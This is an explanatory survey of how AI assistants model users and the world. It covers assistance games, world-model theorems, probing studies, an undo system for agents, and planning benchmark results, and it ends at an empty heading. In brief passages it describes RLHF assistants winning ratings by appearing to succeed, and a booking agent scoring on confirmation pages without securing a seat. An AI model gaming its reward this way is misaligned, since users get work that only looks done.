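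In a puzzle with doors and keys and in a simulated household, CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that could also read images. CLIPS uses a language model to judge the wording, but keeps the probabilities of the possible goals in a list that a person can read. This design is still relevant, though the result is weak evidence about current models. CLIPS could consider every possible goal because there were only four in the puzzle and between six and twelve in the household.

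CLIPS also excludes the robot's own behaviour from the evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had stood still so far might conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. A booking assistant could make a similar mistake by treating flights it selected itself as strong evidence of the user's taste.

### Assistance games

In inverse planning, the assistant only watches the user, but people can also teach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. They therefore describe the situation as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state of the world,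 choose an action, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The parameter θ represents what the human wants, and only the human knows it.

They illustrate the game with office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

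Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot at first considers all values of θ equally likely. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot would conclude only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who does what would be best without the robot doesn't give it the best information.

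They also prove that the human and robot can achieve the best possible result even if the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ. What the human has done or said matters only through its effect on that belief. The only information an assistant needs about its user is therefore an accurate set of probabilities for what she might want. The proof doesn't require the assistant to store these probabilities in a separate component.

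For years, researchers could solve only toy versions of the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needed exponentially less computation and did not require the human to be perfectly rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) then applied the idea to a much larger problem, helping people build houses in a version of Minecraft. That problem has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier experiments.

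Stuart Russell, who worked on all three papers, has argued that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more immediate use for them, as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. An assistant trained with RLHF can earn a good rating by appearing to succeed, and because people rate single answers, it has little reason to ask questions that would help later. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wanted, so it gains nothing by deceiving her.

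In the Minecraft experiment, only the player sees the blueprint of the house. Both the player and the assistant gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block. With a standard trial-and-error learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts which block the player wants at each location, another predicts the player's next move, and a search program uses both predictions to try out actions in simulation.

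Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero would remove the other incorrect blocks without being told.

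The study shows that an assistant can learn to help with a goal it has never seen, but it is less clear evidence that an assistant needs a separate user model. In simulations, an AssistanceZero network without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing to the house, so the assistant did need information about its user. But the assistant performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, which meant it no longer used its explicit predictions to choose actions. The predictions were still useful for training, and a person could read them to see what the assistant expected.

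The imitation-trained assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, since it learned to help from recordings of only nine building sessions. The study did not involve language models. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training them by the same method, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it, but they have not tested this.

### Common ground in a conversation

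If the assistant lists the 6:00 and 9:00 flights and the user answers "the later one", the assistant can tell she means the 9:00 flight only because both of them have the list in mind. Linguists call this shared understanding common ground. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that an assistant must represent common ground explicitly and keep it stable. In his example, one person says "he will come", and the other understands that "he" is Fred, perhaps because nobody else is in sight. The second person answers "we will set off then", where "then" means when Fred arrives. Each remark adds facts to the common ground, including facts about what the other person knows and wants.

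Worden would place a common ground module between the user and the language model. It would translate what each writes into symbolic facts, compare these with the facts it already holds, and, if they conflict, ask for clarification or block the message. If context compaction dropped the 8:00 limit, the module would still have it and could block an offer of the 6:00 flight.

He insists on building the module with conventional software because engineers cannot prove general properties of a neural network. He compares a network to a calculator that looks up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he argues, its users know only that it works in those 120 cases. This underestimates testing. If testers draw the 120 cases at random from real use and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in that kind of use is below about 2.5 per cent.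 They still cannot rule out rare errors or errors that an attacker looks for, so a proof would add something.

Other parts of the argument have less support. Worden's paper is a draft by a single author, and it asserts without data that language models have no common ground and no world model. He also acknowledges that translating ordinary sentences into symbolic facts is a difficult research problem. Every proof about the module would depend on that translation. If the translation turned "I'd rather not fly before eight" into an absolute ban, the module would enforce the ban even on the day when only the 6:00 flight could get her to the meeting.

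### A profile that belongs to the user

Some information about the user has to outlast the conversation, and the company that runs the assistant usually stores it. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues for keeping it in a personal data store, separate from any AI system, that the user owns and controls. He complains that assistants work from incomplete and inaccurate information about people, who have no standard way to correct it. He describes this as a failure of integrity, the branch of data security concerned with keeping data correct and preventing unauthorised changes.

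The store would collect information from many sources, including preferences that other systems have inferred, and share it with any AI model the user chooses. She could decide who reads which parts, withdraw access, and see who has used the data. The store would have to resist attacks, be easy to use, and let others, such as a bank considering a loan, verify that its data are accurate. If she corrected the 8:00 limit once, the correction would reach every assistant that used the store, including those from other companies.

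Her control over the store can conflict with the bank's demand for proof, because the bank can't rely on a salary figure that she can edit. Her employer could sign the figure, so that she could withhold it but not change it. Her preferences don't need the same protection, since she is the authority on them.

Schneier works on such technology at the company Inrupt, so he has a professional interest in the proposal. He argues from security principles and reports no trial. Separating the store from the AI would let specialists improve the store's security independently, but would not guarantee that the assistant acts on what it reads there.

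### Where the numbers come from

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows whether to rate the harm of an unwanted booking at 40 or 20. Horvitz replies that designers or users can set the two thresholds directly, without working out utilities. LookOut let users set either thresholds or utilities, and had default values for people who wanted to set neither. Rough values may also be good enough, since halving the harm of an unwanted booking from 40 to 20 lowers the threshold for acting without asking only from 0.95 to 0.9.

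Errors in the probability can do more damage. Suppose the assistant puts p at 0.97, but users turn out to want only 85 per cent of such bookings. It acts and gets an average value of 2.5, when asking would have given 6.5. Developers can detect this error by comparing the assistant's estimates with what users later keep or cancel. An assistant can also keep learning from its user's behaviour, as LookOut did from how its user handled her messages. However, someone who changes four flights a year provides too few cases to tell 0.97 from 0.85. The developer would have to combine data from many travellers, whose preferences may differ from that person's.

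### Inconsistent choices

Inverse planning has trouble with people who don't reliably make the best choice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players who chose nearly optimal moves predicted real players' behavior poorly and built houses much faster than real players did. Adding random noise to the model of the person only partly solves this problem. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* uses the standard noisy model and acknowledges that this model covers only non-systematic departures from the best choice. If someone always underestimates how long it takes to get to the airport, such a model may conclude that she prefers to arrive with little time to spare.

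Researchers have responded by modelling people's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people alternate between planning and acting, and revise their plans as they go. When behaviour included failures and backtracking, their program inferred goals more accurately than methods that assume near-optimal choices. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes mistaken goals and mistaken plans from slips in carrying out a good plan. In Minecraft, the best simulated players combined imitation of real people with some planning, and assistants trained with them generally worked best.

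Allowing for mistakes, exceptions and changing preferences makes the inference more realistic, but it gives the assistant more explanations to tell apart. If the user books a 6:00 flight herself, she may have clicked on the wrong line, made an exception, or stopped minding early departures. The assistant should ignore the booking if it was a mistake, leave her profile alone if it was an exception, and change the profile if her preference has changed. It can't tell which explanation is right from a single booking, but it can find out by asking her.

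### Profiles that go out of date

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game treats a person's preferences, θ, as fixed. Real preferences change, and Schneier complains that assistants can't distinguish who people are from who they used to be. The mathematics can allow for change. Baker and colleagues tested models in which a person's goal could change partway through, and an assistant can become less confident in a preference as it gets older, just as it can with an old seat count.

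For example, suppose 5 per cent of travellers drop a departure limit each year. If the user confirmed hers a year ago, the probability that it still holds is 0.95. With the earlier figures, an assistant about to make a booking that depends on the limit should start asking again after about a year. If undoing the booking cuts the harm to 5, it could rely on the old entry for about ten years. To work this out, the assistant needs the date and source of each entry, which are easy to keep in an explicit record. It also needs a realistic rate of change, though a new job or baby can make many entries wrong in a single day.

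### Privacy

A detailed profile is valuable to thieves, advertisers and anyone else who wants to influence the user. Schneier accepts that a good assistant would need more intimate access than an email provider has, but he says no current AI system comes close to being accurate and discreet enough. He distinguishes read attacks, which expose the user's data, from write attacks, which change it. A write attack on the user model could directly cost her money. For example, an intruder who raised her spending permission from $200 to $20,000 would not need to deceive the assistant again, and every assistant that used the same user model would have the false entry.

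His reply relies on selective disclosure, strong authentication and a log of access. The booking assistant needs the entry "no departures before 8:00" but not the reason for it, which might be a medical condition. The log could show her when somebody raised the spending limit. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. Withdrawing access does not erase what an assistant has already read, and an assistant that sees enough bookings can infer the spending limit.

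She can also choose to store less. Without an entry for early flights, the assistant would have to ask about them each time, at a cost of 2 per booking in the example. Some users will accept that to keep the information to themselves.

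## The case that separate models are not required

People who doubt that an assistant needs separate models give two different reasons. Some argue that a language model able to complete long tasks must already have learned how the world responds to its actions, so a written model would mostly repeat what is in the weights. Others want the assistant to look up the real state before it acts, ask before it does anything permanent, and be able to reverse everything else, largely regardless of what the model has learned.

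### Competence as evidence of a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, the probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

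In the theorem, a goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

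Under these conditions, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability, and the error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The limit shrinks as the agent improves or handles deeper goals. Take the 70 per cent chance, from the flight example, that the last seat on flight B is still free after forty minutes:

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
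|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one would reveal the probability quite precisely if it did so on very long goals.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of goals and sees which one it pursues. Suppose the forty-minute wait happens twenty times, each time starting with one free seat. The agent can aim for the seat to survive at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. It cannot influence the seat, so its choice is a bet. When r is 13, "at most 13" has a 39 per cent chance and "more than 13" has 61 per cent. When r is 14, the chances are 58 and 42 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches its bet at r = 14, and 14 out of 20 gives the right answer, 0.7. An agent with a δ of 0.4 might switch at 13, 14 or 15, because at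 13 and 14 the worse bet is still more than 60 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. The observer's estimate would then be between 0.65 and 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state produces a complete world model.

The proof holds regardless of how engineers built or trained the agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that learns to handle varied long tasks must also learn a world model. They also prove that this conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work at the next step, but not how likely it is to work.

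### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that any existing assistant is competent enough for it to apply. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a less-than-optimal agent that chooses its actions based on the current state and goal cannot keep to a single failure rate over goals of unlimited depth. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99 per cent as well as an optimal agent at each of 300 independent sub-goals does only about 5 per cent as well on the whole series.

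Richens and colleagues tested an agent that breaks the condition. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely on some goals at every depth they tried. They could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agent did well on average.

A low average error can hide a serious error in a single step. Lu and colleagues observe that success on the web often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of anything it never relies on. For example, an assistant may have learned exactly what booking does but nothing about how cancelling affects a return flight. Lu and colleagues therefore certify each transition separately. For δ below 0.5, their limit on the error is 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).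 With P = 0.7, n = 20 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06, while the formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0.16. However, Lu and colleagues' procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent has learned a step the tester already understands but can't reveal how an unfamiliar website behaves.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent's choices reflect rare events. Suppose that cancelling an outbound ticket also cancels the return flight 1 per cent of the time. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of up to about 0.015, so the agent's choices could be consistent with a probability of zero.

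A more basic gap, for an assistant, is that the theorem assumes every state can be reached from every other, which means any action can be undone. Buying a non-refundable ticket or deleting a file with no backup violates this assumption, so the theorem as it stands does not cover the actions that people worry about most.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees everything. For agents that act at random, the result requires a δ below ½. An agent that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would win half the time whichever was true. That is at least half as good as the best bet, but the agent's choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between one outcome r times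 in a row and the opposite outcome s times in a row.

Cifuentes points out that in the extension to agents that see only part of the state, the goals, oddly, still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one with no sign that it has done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to learn the underlying world at all. Developers set this second kind of goal when they reward a booking assistant whenever a confirmation page appears. The assistant could get a perfect score without learning whether the airline holds a seat for the user.

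Extracting the model is a separate problem. The toy environment of Richens and colleagues already has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and their method queries the agent repeatedly about each one. For an assistant that works with email, airlines and banks, nobody could list the states. Richens and colleagues leave practical methods to future work, and they stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A user who wants to correct her assistant still has no explicit model to edit.

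### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search for a model in a network's internal activity. They usually train a probe, a small program, to predict some fact from that activity. In the best-known case, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still recover the whole position. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different position, the network predicted moves legal in that position. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the network uses the information.

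The original probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. Later researchers succeeded with linear probes, which only take weighted sums, once they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes are over 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board.

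These results answer part of Marcus's complaint that nobody can find anything like a chess program's board inside a language model, but they come from a very favourable case. The network had only one game to learn, the board has 64 squares, and the list of moves always determines the position exactly. The assistant's record doesn't determine the current situation in this way, because nothing in it changes when another traveller buys the last seat on flight B.

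Similar work exists for users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama 2 Chat, a language model with 13 billion parameters. A dashboard displayed the results beside the conversation and let users change them. A follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues), reports similar internal user models in several chatbots with public weights. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the approach to 13 attributes in three newer models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The method alters an attribute by averaging the model's internal activity for each group of users and pushing the model from one average towards the other.

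A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. If a user mentions her grandchildren, any program that reads her message can guess that she isn't twenty. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing the score with a floor, the best prediction from simple information such as the words themselves, and a ceiling, the best prediction from everything the network receives. The informative figure is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). In an invented example, if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, a score of 0.6 means the network recovered only an eighth of what it could have added. If the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, the same score means it recovered five sixths.

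Garg then retested four well-known claims, about geography, truth, the Othello board and users' demographics, against a baseline computed from the text alone. Some held up, but the text largely explained others. If the text alone explains a probe's score, the model may still represent its user, but the score is poor evidence that it does. A better test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change.

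Demographic attributes are also not what a booking assistant most needs. It can't tell from the user's age whether she will leave before 8:00, and if it guessed, it would be applying a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studies this problem by comparing users who state their background when they introduce themselves with users who do not. A dashboard would let the user see and correct such a guess, but her profile would then no longer be purely implicit, so supporters of explicit models could reasonably count the dashboard in their favour.

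### Training the model to do better

In practice, the implicit view means improving the language model itself. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that trains a model first to predict the result of each action and then to complete tasks. One network both predicts and acts, whereas Zhu notes that other projects, such as WebDreamer and WebWorld, use a separate simulator for prediction. Agents trained with the method beat agents that had only the task training by 6.9 points on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form, and by 5.7 points on τ² Bench, which simulates customer service. These gains show that training can put useful knowledge of consequences into the agent, but the comparison was with agents that had less training, not with a separate model that had the same information.

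Developers can also train models to behave in particular ways. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly set out how each company wants its models to behave. Ideally, an assistant stays within the scope of the request, avoids side effects and takes account of wishes the user did not state. If a user asked it to change her flight, it would leave her hotel booking alone, find out whether cancelling her existing ticket affects the return leg, and check with her before choosing a 6:00 departure.

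An advantage of this approach over formal descriptions is that a well-trained model may respond sensibly to a visa problem that nobody anticipated, while the PDDL files for the flight cover only what somebody thought to write in them. However, training encodes the developer's document in weights that people can't read. The user can still read what the developer intended, but neither she nor the developer can look up how the model will apply it to her trip. They can test the model on many trips and measure how often it behaves well, though this doesn't guarantee that it will behave well on hers.

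### Looking, asking and being able to go back

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, a view that Richens and colleagues set out to challenge. This is sensible advice for an assistant with tools. The airline's system has the current seat count, so the assistant can check it immediately before booking instead of relying on a reading from forty minutes earlier. After booking, it can check the user's reservations to confirm that she holds ticket B before cancelling ticket A. An assistant that works this way needs no elaborate belief about the seat, and it doesn't matter much whether its knowledge of airlines is explicit or implicit.

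Some steps turn out to be mistakes only after the assistant has taken them, and looking does not help with those. Supporters of this view rely instead on asking the user to confirm steps and on undoing them. The assistant has to be selective about which steps it asks her to confirm. With the earlier invented figures, a wanted booking is worth 10 to the user and each question reduces that by 2. In a fifty-step task, asking about every step would subtract 100, far more than the booking is worth, while asking about only the three steps it could not reverse would subtract 6. Because the assistant can undo the other steps, it can take them with less certainty about what she wants.

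### How Planarian restores an earlier state

An hour of an assistant's work is harder to undo than a change to one file, because the assistant may have changed files, running programs and data held by other companies. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to restore all of these together. In the paper's example, an assistant corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report on its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changes in place.

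Planarian runs the assistant's local tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the computer. To save a snapshot, it waits for current tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It then saves the files and the memory of running programs, copying only what has changed since the previous snapshot. It can't copy a remote service this way, so it records the current position in a log of remote calls.

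A proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and the remote service, makes those calls reversible. If the assistant asks to delete records, the proxy copies the affected rows, deletes them, and records which rows the command affected. These three steps run as one database transaction, so either all of them happen or none does. If the assistant adds rows, the proxy keeps their identifiers so that it can delete them later. The proxy refuses any request it cannot reverse.

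To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox and goes through the log in reverse, undoing each remote change made since the snapshot. It then restores the files and programs. It keeps the language model's record of the failed attempt and adds a note describing the restored state and how earlier attempts ended, because the model might otherwise act as if its deleted work still existed, or repeat the same mistake. Planarian can also fork a snapshot, which means starting a second copy of the sandbox to try a different approach. The copy cannot use a remote service unless that service can create separate branches of its own data.

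Taking snapshots and rolling back adds little time. Guo and colleagues recorded assistants at work and replayed their tool calls with and without Planarian. Taking a snapshot after every call and rolling back at the end added about 1 per cent to the time for nine system administration tasks and 3 per cent for fifty database tasks. The tests did not measure how many harmful mistakes users managed to reverse. In a separate experiment with the video game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored fifteen times as much as one that could not. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the improvement was 1.4 times. Mistakes are apparent at once in a game, but often are not on a booking site.

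The remote part works only for databases that use the query language SQL, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. That assumption often fails for airline seats. If the assistant cancels ticket A and another traveller takes the seat, no log of past calls can bring it back.

### Fifty steps

Checks and undo can make a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has fifty steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The task then succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. If the assistant catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm, only one step in a thousand is left with an unrepaired error, and the task succeeds with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent.

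| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance that all fifty steps end well |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Half | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 95% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99.5% |

Training a language model to make a tenth as many errors would have the same effect as adding checks that catch nine in ten, so developers can reach 95 per cent through better training, better checks or both. However, checks that wrongly flag 2 per cent of correct steps will interrupt the user unnecessarily about once per task.

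Real errors are seldom independent. A hundred tasks of this kind contain about fifty errors. If those errors all fall in ten tasks, perhaps because the assistant misunderstood the request at the start, the other ninety succeed without any checks. But later checks are likely to miss this kind of error, especially if the same language model does the checking.

### Mistakes that checks miss and actions that last

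A check compares what happened with what the assistant intended. When the intention itself is wrong, they agree. If the assistant books the 6:00 flight, the airline confirms it, the reservation appears in the user's account and every reading of the real state is correct. The different safeguards would deal with the errors in the flight example as follows:

| Mistake | Looking up the real state | Asking the user | Undo |
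|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on an old seat count | Catches it if the assistant looks just before booking | Rarely helps, because she can't see the count either | Not needed if the booking simply fails |
| Cancelling A before booking B | Misses it | Catches it if she thinks about the order | Works only if flight A still has a seat |
| Booking the 6:00 flight | Misses it | Catches it if the question gives the departure time | Works if she notices while she can still get a refund |
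| Losing the return leg | Catches it only if the assistant looks up the return booking | Catches it only if the question mentions the return | May cost more, or fail if the flight has filled up |

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. A user who first looks at her booking at 5:00 on Thursday morning can no longer use a 24-hour refund period. Other actions are permanent. An assistant can apologize for an email, but it can't make the recipient forget it. A bank may be unable to recover money from a fraudster, and nobody can take back a medical record once a stranger has read it. An assistant that refused every such action, as Planarian's proxy does, would be safe but unable to send email. The obvious compromise is to let it send an email after the user approves.

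An assistant that asks for approval only before permanent steps still needs information about which steps are permanent and how to undo the others. In Planarian, programmers write this information separately for each kind of remote service. This creates a small action model outside the language model that lists what each action changes and how to reverse it. A developer could instead let the language model classify the steps, but then the assistant wouldn't ask the user before a permanent step that the model had misclassified as reversible.

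## Whether language models can plan

The best language models now solve hard planning problems about as often as programs built for planning, when given a complete and correct description of the problem. GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT, solves none of the same problems. Language models still score poorly on some tests that describe problems less formally or leave less room to reason, and some of these low scores come from 2026 models.

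### Stacking blocks

In 2022, Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University built *PlanBench*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can plan. It has about 26,000 prompts and starts from two problem domains that researchers already used to compare planning programs. In Logistics, vehicles deliver packages. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time to build specified stacks on a table.

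Each domain also has a disguised version, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects, actions and facts. In the flight example, the rule that cancelling requires a ticket might become "x41 requires q7". This doesn't affect a classical planner, which treats names only as labels. A language model trained on many travel stories but unable to work through rules would lose most of the cues it relied on.

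*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested three early models, GPT-3, InstructGPT and BLOOM, on Blocksworld problems disguised with misleading words. The models were asked for the shortest plans, and the best of them solved 8 of 600 problems.

By September 2024, models had improved on ordinary Blocksworld but hardly at all on the disguised version. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave ten models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 376 ordinary problems and 5 disguised ones. GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary problems and 1 disguised one. When the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the disguised problems.

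OpenAI had just released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. With a new disguise made of random strings, it solved 37.3 per cent, while earlier models had scored roughly zero. But it solved only 24 per cent of a set of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, even though these were not disguised.

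When Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 ordinary problems so that no plan could reach the goal, o1-preview identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem.

### Catching up with classical planners

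Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Some Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks. The current version of the paper includes models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

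Each model received the domain and problem files in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners were run on the same tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

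| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stack blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children with allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
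| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks but no disguised ones, so most of the improvement in OpenAI's models came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

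Gemini's lead over the best planner depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201. Between them, the three planners solved at least 253 tasks, since different planners were best in different domains. The result is therefore stronger evidence that language models rival classical planners than that they have overtaken them. Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner, and did about half as well as Scorpion Maidu in Rovers.

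The results on disguised tasks are harder to attribute to memory, but Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original domains. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, for example by inferring Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it lost seven tasks in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its scores should have dropped much further in the domains it didn't recognise. Gemini may still have benefited from recognising some domains, but it can evidently plan with unfamiliar symbols.

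The language models needed far more computing power than the classical planners. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single disguised task. The test accepted any valid plan, however long. When the user needs the shortest plan, classical planners have a clear advantage because some of them can guarantee it.

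### Questions a planner has to answer

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests the separate pieces of reasoning that go into planning. The benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 1,040 questions from 13 domains, divided equally among eight types. The examples below come from a domain in which a ferry carries one car at a time between docks.

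| Question | Example of a correct answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | With a car on board: unload it here, or sail to the other dock | 25% | 5% | 44% |
| What will this action change? | Unloading puts the car on the dock and empties the ferry | 78% | 77% | 89% |
| Which fact can never become true? | None, in some ferry problems | 32% | 24% | 66% |
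| Which action can never become possible? | Sailing from a dock to the same dock | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Which step of this plan fails first? | Loading a car that is already on board | 62% | 53% | 26% |
| Which steps are unnecessary? | A crossing there and straight back | 54% | 52% | 46% |
| What must happen in every successful plan? | A car that has to cross is on board at some point | 29% | 20% | 56% |
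| Which action brings the goal closer? | Load a car that has to cross | 55% | 36% | 80% |

Kokel and colleagues conclude that the models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying which actions are possible. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a strict test, in which an answer counts only if it lists every possible action and no others. Most problems have fewer than ten possible actions, but those in one household domain have 66 on average. A model that judged each action correctly 95 per cent of the time would get a list of eight right about two-thirds of the time, but a list of 66 only 3 per cent of the time. Partial credit raises o1-preview's score on this question from 44 to 57 per cent, which is still low.

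The answer format also affected some of the other scores. When o1-preview named the wrong step as the first to fail, it was off by exactly one step in 86 per cent of cases, so it may well have found the fault and then miscounted.

### Corridors and grids

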